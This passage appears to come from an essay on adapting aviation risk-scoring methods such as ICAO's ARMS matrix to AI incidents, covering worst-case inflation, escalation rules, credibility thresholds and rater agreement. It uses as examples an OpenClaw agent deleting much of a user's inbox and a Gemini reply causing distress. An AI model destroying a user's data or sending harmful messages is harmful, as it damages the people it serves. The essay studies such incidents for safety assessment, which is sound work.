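| Case and view of the barriers | Most credible accident | Barriers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw: no copies, user nearby | Much of an inbox lost | Minimal | 20 |
| OpenClaw: service can restore everything | Much of an inbox lost | Effective | 2 |
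| OpenClaw: no copies, user nearby by luck | Much of an inbox lost | Not effective | 100 |
| Gemini: relative and reader's judgement both count | Distress needing treatment | Limited | 4 |
| Gemini: only luck prevented worse | Distress needing treatment | Not effective | 100 |
| Gemini: relative and reader's judgement both count | One death | Limited | 21 |
| Gemini: only luck prevented worse | One death | Not effective | 500 |

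The last row shows a weakness of the matrix. A rater can reach 500, five times the highest OpenClaw score in the table, for a message that probably had only a small chance of seriously injuring this student. The chance was small mainly because few people would harm themselves after reading such a message, which is not a barrier in the usual sense. According to ICAO's slides, the method considers only the remaining barriers and omits the overall probability of the worst outcome. This works tolerably for an agent that will keep deleting until something stops it, but it can greatly overstate the danger of an offensive chatbot reply, which usually causes no serious harm even if nothing intervenes.

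The matrix is therefore better suited to agent mishaps that were halted than to outputs that went viral. For a viral output, a rater should first ask how often such a message would lead to serious injury if there were no barriers. A very low frequency is a reason to choose a lower row.

### Limiting speculation

Asking people for a worst case invites them to speculate, and a rater with some imagination can get from a deleted email to a ruined career. Even a realistic worst case inflates the score if the rater ignores its probability. When an event ends either in one fixed loss or in none, the inflation is easy to calculate:

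worst case / potential severity = h / (p × h) = 1 / p

The agent with a 40% chance of destroying 10,000 files has a potential severity of 4,000 files, and the worst case is 2.5 times that. With a 1% chance, the worst case would be 100 times the potential severity. Asking about the worst case therefore exaggerates rare harms the most, which is a particular problem when rating famous chatbot outputs.

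Judging by the European figures, high scores can become routine. Werfelman reports that 103 of the 114 airline accidents and serious incidents in 2017 counted as higher risk under an early version of the scheme. Officials had already singled these events out as serious, so the proportion doesn't prove that the scores were inflated. But a label that applies to 90% of the events does little to help investigators choose between them.

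A fixed escalation rule would limit how much worse raters may imagine an event becoming. For example, they could assume that whatever stopped the event had failed, keep every other known fact the same, and trace the event until another barrier or the limit of the agent's permissions would stop it. In the OpenClaw case, raters could consider the loss of the inbox but not a leak of company secrets. In the Gemini case, they would assume that the relative was absent, but not that the student was suicidal. The possible death of another user would belong in a separate assessment of all such replies. ARMS similarly uses one method for events that have happened and another for continuing hazards.

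European assessors already follow a rule of this kind for severity. They classify the possible number of deaths by the aircraft's size and how close it was to a populated or high-risk area, so they don't have to imagine the crash in detail. The equivalent for an AI agent would be the number and type of records its permissions allowed it to reach, which a company can look up.

A one-change rule misses accidents that need two further failures. If the same weakness would disable two barriers, such as an alert and a backup that run on one server, raters should assume that both fail. ICAO lists a related limitation of the ARMS method, which is that it treats an accident as a simple chain of events.

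The rule also applies to incidents that ended in harm. An agent that destroyed 500 files might have destroyed 10,000 if nobody had noticed. If raters consider worse outcomes only for near misses, they will compare the possible harm of near misses with the actual harm of other incidents, and near misses will look too serious.

### What counts as credible

Raters can stretch "credible" to fit almost any opinion. ARMS raters look for the most credible accident, and European assessors look for the "worst likely" one. Jiao and colleagues' coders recorded a plausible worst case, and they agreed with each other only moderately. Two raters can accept the same facts about the Gemini message and still disagree about whether a death was credible.

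A scheme could set a numerical threshold, for example by calling an outcome credible if it would follow at least once in 100 such events after the last barrier failed. Raters would still disagree, but they could see that they disagree about a probability. Another option is to accept only outcomes that have happened before. This would improve agreement but repeat the airlines' mistake of learning mainly from near misses that resembled past accidents.

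### Agreement without accuracy

Several independent raters can reduce the effect of one person's odd opinion. If a single reviewer's scores have a reliability of 0.52, as in the hospital research, a standard formula predicts the reliability of an average of k reviewers:

reliability of the average = 0.52k / (1 + 0.52(k − 1))

With three reviewers it rises to 0.76. The evidence from practice is mixed. *Forecasts or fortune-telling* (2017) concludes that combining several experts' judgements can improve assessments of safety risk, and finds no evidence that complicated methods of combining them work better than simple ones. But Hutchinson and colleagues cite research by Hofer and colleagues in which having several people review the same case notes did not improve the results.

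Simply combining raters' ARMS scores still needs care, because the scores rise steeply. If three raters give the OpenClaw case 2, 20 and 100, the mean is 41 and the median is 20. If the third rater changes 100 to 500, the mean rises to 174 but the median stays at 20. The median is therefore safer for small panels.

Adding raters cannot remove an error that they all share, and a structured form can create such an error. A form with no question about backups, for example, will lead all the raters to overlook them, and their agreement may look excellent. Reports of agreement should therefore include a test of accuracy, such as a comparison with raters who did not know the outcome.

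Reporting a range shows the remaining uncertainty. For the OpenClaw case, "20, range 2 to 100" is a more honest rating than 20 alone. The rating should come with the fact that would narrow the range most, which here is whether the email service kept copies. If the service confirms that it could have restored every message, the range shrinks to a single score of 2, regardless of how the incident ended. Users can sort a database by the middle score, then check whether two incidents' ranges overlap before treating one as worse.
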